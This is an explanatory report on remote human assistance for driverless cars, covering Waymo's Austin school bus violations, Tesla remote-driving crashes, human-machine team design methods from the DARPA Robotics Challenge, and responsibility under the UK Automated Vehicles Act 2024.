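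The NTSB's investigation is not finished. The board has added another illegal school bus passing, which happened on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

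Waymo's defence is its overall record. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents by mid-January, none with a collision, and that the company's chief safety officer said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That claim is believable given how the other drivers on East Oltorf Street behaved, but it doesn't explain why the violations continued after a recall meant to stop them.

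### Do the cars reject unsafe advice?

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said its cars are designed to reject unsafe path suggestions, and that it checks this in every software release. It cited a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

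The Austin case disproves the broad claim that the car's computer rejects bad advice. Koopman (2026) responds to that claim in a set of slides with "Apparently not for school buses". The claim may well still hold for suggested paths, because the car can compare a path with what its sensors detect and reject one that would hit a cyclist. When an assistant answers a factual question, the car has much less to check the answer against, because it requested help after failing to determine the answer itself.

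It need not treat the answer as certain, though. Suppose the car put the chance of an active school bus at 90% when it stopped, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a strong suspicion can remain after one contrary answer from a fairly reliable person. Passing a bus at those odds would be reckless when waiting takes perhaps a minute. A second "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.4% if the two assistants' errors were independent, but they might not be, because both would be looking at the same images.

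Second opinions would also double the work of answering these questions, which is a problem for a company trying to shorten its queue. A sensible compromise might be to require them only where a wrong "go" could kill someone and a wrong "wait" would do little harm. Dark traffic lights fit that description less well, because waiting there can block a whole junction.

Remote assistants also do useful work that a car cannot. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, who had minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. One wrong answer in Austin doesn't show how often assistants are wrong, or how often they prevent a mistake. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and suspends their certification when they make an error, so it has much of the evidence outsiders lack.

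#### Who is accountable for the answer

Waymo logs every exchange, so it can trace the answer to a particular employee or contractor. The law is less clear about who is responsible for the result. Waymo says its automated system is responsible for all real-time driving decisions, while Koopman objects that a machine cannot be held accountable. A person who phones a friend for advice remains responsible for what they do next, but an empty car has no such person. Koopman calls the risk "accountability laundering", in which the company says that assistants have no safety role and then attributes the decision to the AI.

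In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida quotes an interviewee, Gallun, on US law. If a law defines a "remote driver" as the vehicle's operator, ordinary driving law largely applies, and the employer may be liable for its employee's mistakes. If a law defines the automated system as the driver, the legal status of remote assistance is unclear. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses responsibility more directly.

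### When Tesla's remote staff take the wheel

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. They can give advice, change a car's path or nudge it forwards or backwards, and as a last resort they can drive it. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, an operator may take over only at 2 mph or less and drive no faster than 10 mph. Remote driving lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

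Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. They appear in the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla kept the descriptions of its crashes confidential until May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

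| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | The operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | The operator hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | The operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

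The Houston crash, report 13781-15395, is the first that Tesla formally coded as remote operation. It caused only minor damage and no injuries. Both Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. This is true by definition, because interventions that go well don't produce crash reports. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so the three crashes could have come from 30 attempts or 30,000.

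The reports do show what kind of error to expect, since all three operators hit stationary objects at speeds within Tesla's limit. Markey's office says that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous in remote driving. A car at 9 mph travels 1.2 m in that time, and the operator cannot feel the kerb or the slope. Tesla says that remote commands must stay within a "safety envelope". Its examples of what this covers include speed, acceleration, connection quality and the health of the car's systems, but not a check for obstacles in the path.

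Waymo's approach avoids this danger by letting the car control its own movements. The one exception is a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road from the lane next to it, which lets a specialist prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. A car that relies on advice can remain stuck if it finds no acceptable way to follow it. In that case Motional sends someone to the scene. Tesla's method may clear the road sooner, but the car can't reject the person's commands at the moment when the person has the poorest view.

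### Rules for a job with few federal standards

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance as of 31 March 2026, but regulators can still act on the consequences of remote assistance. NHTSA collects crash reports, and in October 2025 it opened an investigation into Waymo and school buses. According to Zoox's reply, NHTSA also gave Zoox an exemption that explicitly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices.

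Companies otherwise rely on voluntary guidance. An industry consortium published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023, and Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that guidance in 2025. The auditors visited a centre, reviewed the training and confirmed that staff were assisting the cars rather than driving them. Passing the audit did not prevent the backlog in December or the wrong answer in January.

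California has gone further than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox cited in its letter. On 28 April 2026 the state approved wider rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Several provisions affect situations in which remote assistance may fail:

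- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised, as well as collisions and certain system failures. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the details depend on the type of permit.
- Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.
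- The California DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather. The freeway ban in November was a restriction of this general kind.
- Local officials can close areas to driverless cars in an emergency, as Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, reports. Cars already inside must leave at once, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

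These provisions let officials respond to a failure or contain it, but do less to show beforehand whether 70 assistants can cope with a blackout. The law professor Matthew Wansley focuses on this problem in *Backroom Drivers*, an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). He regards remote assistance as safety-critical whether the assistant gives advice or steers, and proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

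In an adversarial audit, the auditor actively looks for failures. Auditors could send remote assistants realistic scenes with known answers, including a school bus partly hidden by traffic, and measure how often the assistants answer incorrectly. They could also give a simulated car bad answers and see which ones it accepts. This would test the companies' claim about unsafe advice far more directly than a review of training records.

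An emergency simulation would be a good way to test how a company handles a blackout. A regulator might specify that 1,000 cars encounter failed traffic signals within ten minutes while a tenth of the assistants lose their connection, then require that no car block a junction for more than two minutes. The company could meet the requirement by adding staff, sorting requests better, having the cars send fewer of them, or running a smaller fleet. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, similarly recommends that operations centres be able to monitor their fleets through disruptions and degraded systems. Smith adds that planning should cover tow crews as well as assistants, and should involve local officials, who often know the streets best despite having the least authority over the cars.

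This leaves room for the flexibility that companies want. They argue that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. A law requiring one assistant for every 20 cars might soon leave assistants idle, and it still wouldn't guarantee quick answers when requests surge. May Mobility adds that companies measure requests differently, so published rates could mislead.

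Wansley accepts much of this and would let companies choose how to manage a risk once regulators have exposed it. The industry's argument works well against a fixed staffing ratio but less well against sharing request rates, error rates and longest waits confidentially with a regulator, who can protect trade secrets and allow for differences in measurement.

Geofencing is the proposal closest to what California has adopted. It could keep more robotaxis from entering a blacked-out district, which would reduce traffic and the number of questions to remote assistants. But an order to leave doesn't help cars that are already boxed in, as many were near the Presidio on 4 July. Two weeks later, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).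 Officials can predict the crowds at a fireworks display, so they could close the area to robotaxis hours before the roads fill. A power cut comes without warning, so the cars already on the street will depend on the software and staff the company has at the time.

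## Designing the team: the IHMC robot and the methods that followed

In Austin, the remote assistant gave the Waymo car a wrong answer about the school bus, and nothing in their exchange caught the mistake. While still designing the software and the display, engineers can look for such gaps by analysing the person and the machine as a team.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set out a method for doing this in *Coactive Design*. Several of them worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which used the method to design its entry in the DARPA Robotics Challenge. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held this competition between 2013 and 2015 to encourage teams to develop robots that could help after disasters.

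### Three rounds over a poor connection

| Round | Tasks | Connection between operator and robot | IHMC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, 2013 | Walking over rough ground, connecting a hose and driving a car, with five versions of each | A delay of at least half a second, and limits on data | 1st of 26 teams, with 52 of 60 points |
| Trials, 2013 | Eight separate tasks, such as opening doors and closing valves, with 30 minutes for each | Alternating between a good link and one with a tenth of the capacity and a one-second delay | 2nd of 16, with 20 of 32 points |
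| Finals, 2015 | Eight tasks in an hour, including driving, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs | Short bursts of data separated by blackouts while the robot was indoors | 2nd of 23, with all eight tasks done in 50 minutes 26 seconds |

In the virtual round, every team controlled the same simulated humanoid robot, Atlas. IHMC used a real Atlas in the later rounds. For the Finals, DARPA took away the robots' power cables, safety ropes and wired connections. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

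*Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment for disrupting the signal, describes the connection between the robot and its operators, who sat in a garage about 400 metres away. Commands travelled over a permanent channel that carried 9,600 bits a second. Camera and laser data came over a much faster channel, but while the robot was indoors this channel opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A single burst could carry as much data as the slow channel could in almost nine hours.

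DARPA hoped these limits would push teams towards more autonomous robots. IHMC instead focused on helping the operator and robot work together, and accepted that it would lose some credit in the virtual round for using more data.

### Interdependence analysis, step by step

Johnson and colleagues think designers should not simply divide a job into tasks for the person and tasks for the machine, because two parties often depend on each other within a single task. Meeting one need can also create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around, for example, needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Dependencies are "hard" if the job cannot be done without them and "soft" if they only make success more likely, as a warning can.

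To find these dependencies, designers carry out an interdependence analysis:

1. They break the job into small tasks and list the capacities that each one requires, such as sensing, knowledge or physical skill.
2. They list the possible arrangements, for example the robot performing a task with the operator's support, or the reverse.
3. They rate how well each party could perform the task and how much the other could help, using the colours below.
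4. They choose which arrangements to build, then work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. They repeat the analysis whenever they add a feature, because it may remove a form of help that the team relied on.

| Colour | For the party performing the task | For the party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
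| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The three requirements in step 4 apply in both directions. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and what it knows. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

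#### Picking up a hose

In one task of the virtual round, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a pipe and turn a valve. The table covers four of the capacities needed for the first part.

| Capacity | Robot | Operator | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the hose | Cannot do it | Finds it easy | The operator needs to see the robot's camera and laser data, and to be able to mark the hose's position for the robot |
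| Carrying out footsteps | Must do it alone | Cannot help with balance because of the half-second delay | The engineers put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable |
| Positioning the hand | Not always reliable | Not always reliable, but each can help the other | The operator needs to see the planned arm position before the robot moves, and to be able to change it |
| Verifying the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a view around the robot's hand | The operator needs to see the scene from any angle, and to be able to pause the robot |

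The engineers decided that software would never recognise the hose as reliably as the operator could, so they spent their time on other things instead.

The design also gave the team a way to recover when the robot was wrong about where the hose was:

1. The operator places a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional display, and the robot uses its position to plan footsteps and hand movements.
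2. Errors build up in the robot's estimate of its own position. On the display, the virtual hose drifts away from the laser measurements of the real one.
3. The operator notices the gap and drags the virtual hose back into place.
4. The planned hand positions move with it, because the software defines them relative to the hose. The robot then calculates new arm movements.
5. The display shows the next arm position in green if the robot can reach it and in red if it cannot. The operator can accept the movement, change it or skip it.

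Here the operator assesses the uncertainty and the robot does most of the replanning. The operator corrects the robot's model of the hose, and the robot calculates how to move its joints. In five attempts at the hose task, the operator repositioned virtual objects 34 times after first placing them, and the team scored 19 of 20 points.

#### How automation removed the operator's help

IHMC's engineers had first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of commands and playing it back. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The engineers then let the operator step through the sequence and see each movement in advance, but if one movement was wrong, the operator had to abandon the whole sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip individual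 movements.

During the five attempts, the team ran about 50 of these sequences, half of them without intervention. The operator averaged nine pauses and seven corrections per attempt. Eight sequences failed even with this help, and the team recovered from all of them.

Rarely used controls also mattered, and removing them for lack of use would have been a serious mistake. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm and the other 1% by setting individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five attempts without that 1%.

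#### What the design still missed

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes two falls on the first day of the Finals. The robot first fell while stepping down from concrete blocks. The operators needed to change its posture for this kind of step, but they didn't recognise that this was one. It later fell on the stairs, when the team was rushing and the software had a bug. The next day the team fixed the bug, worked more slowly and completed the course.

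The operators could direct the robot's posture, but this did not help because they did not foresee that the step would take its ankle to its limit. IHMC had partly prepared for such lapses by giving the main operator a co-pilot, who read from a checklist based on mistakes made during practice. Two more people planned strategy, so one robot took four people to run. This arrangement suits a robot that can stand still while people think, but it would be far too expensive for a taxi service.

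### What other methods produce

Other groups have developed methods that give designers different things to work with.

| Method | What designers get | What its developers tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence analysis | A list of what each party must observe, predict and direct | A competition robot |
| Team design patterns | Reusable templates for sharing work, with their requirements and drawbacks | Displays for uncrewed naval boats |
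| Verification of the team | A proof that the person and machine together meet stated safety requirements | Two flight scenarios |
| Early failure analysis | A list of ways each exchange could fail, with causes and effects | An invented air traffic control system |

#### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable template for solving a problem that comes up repeatedly when people and machines share work. It describes who does what, what capabilities the person and the machine each need, and the solution's expected advantages and disadvantages.

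Researchers at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, found it hard to build a consistent set of these patterns. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) therefore links them to eight named levels of automation, adapted from a NASA scale. At the lowest level, "human", the person has no help from automation. At the highest, "mission delegation", the person sets a goal but cannot follow progress or intervene.

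The researchers built displays for two of the levels and tried them with two naval experts in a scenario with increasing time pressure. At "task delegation", the machine proposes actions and the person selects one. At "goal delegation", the machine chooses and starts an action, and the person can only intervene afterwards. Neither level was best throughout, so the researchers designed a mixed pattern in which the machine gathers and interprets information and carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, but a person approves safety-critical actions. They tried this pattern with two more experts.

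In the detailed version of the pattern, the machine may carry out a safety-critical action after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out, so if the operator is distracted, the action goes ahead without approval. This may be right for avoiding a collision, but it would be alarming for an action that escalates a conflict. Anyone who reuses the pattern should decide for each action whether the machine goes ahead or stops when the operator doesn't respond. The pattern does let designers lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to fully automatic mode during a mission.

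#### Proving that a pilot and co-pilot are safe together

Engineers at Collins Aerospace developed a more mathematical method with NASA funding. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis writes that they specify the roles of a human pilot and an automated co-pilot, then verify that the pair meets its safety requirements. They verify the co-pilot's software separately.

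The engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system guarantees certain behaviour provided that the other parts meet their own guarantees. Suppose an aircraft remains safe if someone stops using a faulty sensor within 10 seconds. The co-pilot guarantees a warning within 2 seconds, and the model assumes that the pilot responds within 5 seconds of the warning. The total is 7 seconds, so the team meets the requirement. If the pilot takes 9 seconds, the total is 11 and the proof fails. The designer could then make the warning earlier or let the co-pilot disconnect the sensor.

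These figures are invented, but the Collins engineers did analyse an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing, and they counted a delayed pilot response as a possible fault. They also let the co-pilot learn how early a pilot wanted to be warned about a sensor, and proved that the co-pilot still met its requirements.

This clearly improves on an analysis that assumes the pilot always responds in time, but the proof cannot show how long real pilots take. A model containing Boeing's assumption about pilot reaction times on the 737 MAX could have produced a valid proof of a dangerous design.

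#### Looking for failures early

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the points where information passes between person and machine. "Left shifting" is engineers' jargon for doing work earlier in a project. Their analysis has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do.
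2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point. For example, the machine's output might be inaccurate, biased or too sensitive to small changes, and the person might misuse it or ignore it.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

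Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. Tracing this failure backwards leads to possible causes, such as unusual data or a landing order that keeps changing when the input changes slightly. Tracing it forwards shows that the controller might learn to ignore the system or might accept its advice without understanding it. The designers could respond by making the system change the order only for a substantial reason.

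If designers had applied the same steps to Waymo's remote assistance, they would have asked early on what a wrong answer from an assistant could cause. But Larwood and colleagues only illustrate their method, and have not tested whether engineers who use it find more failures than those who don't.

### Do these methods improve results?

IHMC's placings are weak evidence for Coactive Design. Its top-two finishes in all three rounds were probably not luck, but they could be explained by its substantial existing software for walking robots and its operators' intensive training. Teams also used different robots in the later rounds. The Japanese company SCHAFT won the Trials with a robot of its own design, scoring seven points more than IHMC, according to Communications of the ACM.

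The virtual round was a fairer comparison because every team used the same robot. The robots of IHMC and second-placed Worcester Polytechnic Institute each fell 12 times, but IHMC scored 52 points to Worcester's 39. This fits Johnson and colleagues' claim that their design helped the team recover from trouble. However, the teams also differed in skill and preparation, and the method's inventors assessed it themselves.

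A study of many teams is more informative. DARPA chose the company Boston Engineering to lead independent researchers who watched how teams at the Finals controlled their robots. Boston Engineering (2022) reports that success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used. Among the interface techniques the researchers compared, only simulating a movement before the robot carried it out made a statistically significant difference. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not.

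Simulating a movement before the robot executes it gives the operator the predictability that Johnson and colleagues recommend, so this result supports part of their approach. However, the teams chose their own techniques, and a well-organised team may be more likely to simulate movements and also more likely to succeed for other reasons. The study also provides little evidence about displays that combine several sensors in one view, because 19 of the 20 teams had them.

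IWL's staff drew a different conclusion from the same event. They saw that the more successful robots tended to use less data and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. But a team can also save data by giving its operator a better display or changing how the operator works. Boston Engineering's researchers examined both the teams' data use and their control methods, and found little correlation between autonomy and performance. Their evidence is stronger because they also observed operators in the control rooms.

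The researchers' journal article, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), found that balancing the capabilities of operator and robot was among the characteristics associated with better performance. This agrees with Coactive Design's general approach but does not independently confirm Boston Engineering's findings, because both sets of findings come from the same competition.

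#### What a better test would involve

Experiments can show that one display works better than another, as the RoboLeader study did with its explanations of new routes. To test whether a particular design method leads engineers to better displays, researchers would have to compare teams of designers who use different methods.

Researchers might give eight design teams the same robot, budget and deadline, and choose four at random to use interdependence analysis. New operators would then use all eight designs on tasks the designers had not seen. If the method made no difference, its four teams would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. Such a result would be much more persuasive than IHMC's medals, though eight complete designs would be expensive.

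The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, concluded that researchers still needed to develop and evaluate engineering methods for human-AI teams. The committee was especially concerned about performance at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do, where a person's help matters most. It found little research or guidance on analysing, designing or evaluating teams for those conditions.

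The committee also warned against relying on tests of the machine alone. An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the reasons only by visiting the clinics. A competition has a similar weakness, because teams can practise. IHMC built copies of most of the tasks in its laboratory, and its operators rehearsed several times a day before the Finals. Emergency workers who use a robot twice a year in unfamiliar buildings might benefit much less from the same design.

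### From a team design to a certificate

These methods can help certifiers by showing which assumptions about people need testing, even without proof that they produce better teams. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which later studied why adding a person makes testing harder, proposed licensing autonomous systems on the basis of evidence about how they make decisions. An authority could grant these licences in stages. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) includes Coactive Design among the techniques that support this scheme, along with formal verification, simulation and better ways of defining requirements.

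Tate and colleagues point out that the conditions in a formal proof can become restrictions in a licence. If the proof holds only in certain surroundings, the licence should limit the system to them. The same reasoning could apply to people, so a licence for IHMC's robot might specify the operator's training, the longest acceptable communication delay and the number of robots one person may control. The operational design domain would then cover the operator and the connection as well as the terrain.

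Testers can also use interdependence analysis to design specific tests. IHMC's design relies on the operator noticing when the virtual hose has drifted. In a simulator, a tester could move the virtual hose five centimetres at random moments and count how often the operator corrects it before the robot closes its hand. By the 3/r rule, 300 trials without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The trials would have to include operators who were tired, busy or not expecting a fault, or the 1% figure would be too low.

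If the 737 MAX's designers had used interdependence analysis, they would have had to consider what pilots could observe, predict and direct during a false activation of MCAS, which might have exposed the gaps in the warnings and manuals. But the colours in an interdependence table are the designers' judgements, and Boeing's engineers might well have coloured the box for recognising the fault green.

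Certifiers should therefore ask for evidence behind each rating that affects safety, and ask again when the system changes. Tate and colleagues expect most learning systems to need continuous certification, because their performance will probably change after approval. A software change can also affect how well the operator performs. In the virtual round, IHMC required its operators to earn full marks on a practice task again after every software change. Waymo recertifies its remote assistants twice a year, which may be enough for updates that don't affect their work. But after an update that changes what assistants see or how the car uses their answers, the assistants and the car are working together in a way nobody has tested.

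## Approval that continues in service: the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

A certificate can go out of date when a company updates its software or a city changes its roads. The UK Parliament tried to address this problem for driverless vehicles in Great Britain by passing the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, the government approves a vehicle before it enters service, continues to monitor it, and can narrow or suspend the approval if the vehicle fails to meet requirements. The Act also sets out in advance which company is responsible for the driving. Most of this system was not yet operating in late 2026, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

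### Who answers for what

The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test", meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. The test therefore permits a remote assistant who answers occasional questions, but not a supervisor who watches constantly, ready to brake.

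Each authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, which gives the operational design domain legal force. The transport secretary could approve a car for dry motorways but not for city centres.

| Who | Main responsibility | When the role applies |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company ("authorised self-driving entity") | Making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test | For every authorised vehicle |
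| Licensed operator | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey | When nobody aboard is in charge |
| User-in-charge | Taking control when the car demands it | When someone aboard could drive but the car is driving itself |
| Government | Monitoring, investigating and imposing sanctions | For as long as the vehicle is in service |

One organisation may be both the responsible company and the operator, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on implementing the Act.

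The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself. This protection can end after the car issues a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and the car must continue to drive safely during it. If the period is ten seconds, the user is still protected if the car runs a red light in the sixth second, but a user who has ignored the demand can be liable if it does so in the twelfth. The user is not liable if the offence happened because the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response.

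The Act does not fix the length of the period. Regulators will have to find out how long people need, or they could repeat Boeing and the FAA's mistake about pilots' reactions.

The government must publish an annual report on the performance of authorised vehicles. It can fine a company, order it to change its practices or make it compensate other road users. It can suspend a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic offence by the vehicle, or on suspicion while it investigates. Withholding safety information is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, or 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury from a danger that the information would have revealed.

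Separate inspectors investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as British investigators already do for air, rail and marine accidents. They can require the police to let them interview a witness first.

### How safe is safe enough?

The Act calls for safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to improve road safety overall. The government published draft principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) and chose to require safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

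The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to instructions from emergency services. The ninth requires a vehicle to recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. A company would therefore have to show before approval that its car can assess its own uncertainty.

The draft contains no numerical target because the government expects British deployments to be too small to provide statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 3.65 million miles a year. At that rate, it would take about 75 years to drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed for a comparison with the US death rate.

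The government argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This does not necessarily follow, because a car might signal, slow down and give way perfectly in every test yet have a rare fault that no human driver shares. Annual monitoring could reveal such a fault, but only after the cars are in use.

In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard. Industry respondents objected that nobody had given a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that it would differ from planned international rules. The first objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the chosen standard, because the government's call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

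### What was in force in late 2026

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on these principles ran until September 2026, and the government expected the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* that the government had not yet formally responded to the evidence it collected on the rest of the framework.

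One part of the Act is already in operation. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run passenger services, including driverless trials. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but under ordinary private-hire licences. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that a licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. At that time, no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

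Taxi-like services under the permit scheme also need consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for giving consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and interaction with emergency services.

### A wrong answer in Leeds

An invented incident shows how the full system might work. A driverless taxi in Leeds reaches a street that contractors have closed for repairs, but the wind has turned the "road closed" sign sideways. The car stops and asks a remote assistant whether the street is closed. The assistant answers "No", as a remote assistant did when asked about the school bus in Austin. The car drives in and breaks a worker's leg. A human driver who passed the sign would have committed an offence.

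The passenger is not responsible, because they were not in charge of the car. The injured worker should be able to claim from the insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes the 2018 Act as the route for meeting civil liability to other road users. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* notes that fleet insurance may also cover remote human intervention.

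It is less clear which company the regulator would act against. Because the car broke a traffic law while driving itself, the regulator can normally fine the responsible company or order it to change its practices. The company escapes these sanctions only if the offence was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to comply with a licensing requirement, and a wrong answer is not necessarily such a failure.

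| What went wrong | Who would probably face sanctions |
|---|---|
| The operator used an untrained assistant, in breach of its licence, and the car had no other way to tell that the street was closed | The operator |
| A properly trained assistant misread the image, and the operator had followed every rule | The responsible company |
| The assistant was untrained, and the car's software also ignored a clear view of the barriers | Both companies |
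| A remote employee switched off the self-driving feature and steered the car past the sign | Possibly the employee, under ordinary driving law, and the operator if it broke a licensing rule |

The last case is different because the Act counts a traffic offence as the vehicle's own only while its self-driving feature is engaged.

The "wholly caused" exception does not apply to suspension. Even if the operator alone was at fault, the government could suspend the car's authorisation.

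The Act's fines and orders apply to companies, not to the assistant personally. The regulator can require a company to make the assistant available for an interview, even if the assistant works abroad. Prosecutors generally cannot use what the assistant says in the interview against them, which should make it easier to be honest about a mistake.

These outcomes depend on licensing rules that the government has not yet written. Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road* reports that the government was still asking how to regulate remote assistance, train remote staff and manage outside suppliers. If the rules require only training, the responsible company will answer for most honest mistakes by remote assistants, but if they also set a maximum error rate, the operator will answer for more of them.

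### Tracing a decision to a person

In most cases, an investigation under the Act needs to identify a responsible company. Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, proposes the stricter requirement that an enquiry be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

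To make this possible, Gillespie arranges the people and machines in a hierarchy and gives each part an "authorised power". This is the range of actions it may take without referring to its superior, and it may take no others. Each part works through these steps:

1. It receives a task and checks that the task is within its authorised power.
2. It predicts the results of possible actions and ranks them.
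3. It checks whether it may carry out the best one, and if not, tries another.
4. If it may not carry out any of them, it goes into a safe state and informs its superior.

A machine-learning program can suggest an action in step 2, but the suggestion still has to pass the check in step 3. The system can also refer certain critical actions to the person in charge before they happen.

In Leeds, the car might be allowed to pass a parked van but not to enter a street that could be closed. The assistant might be allowed to confirm which lane is open but have to refer a possible closure to a supervisor who can check the city's list of roadworks. An enquiry could then establish whether someone exceeded their authority or whether the company had made that authority too broad.

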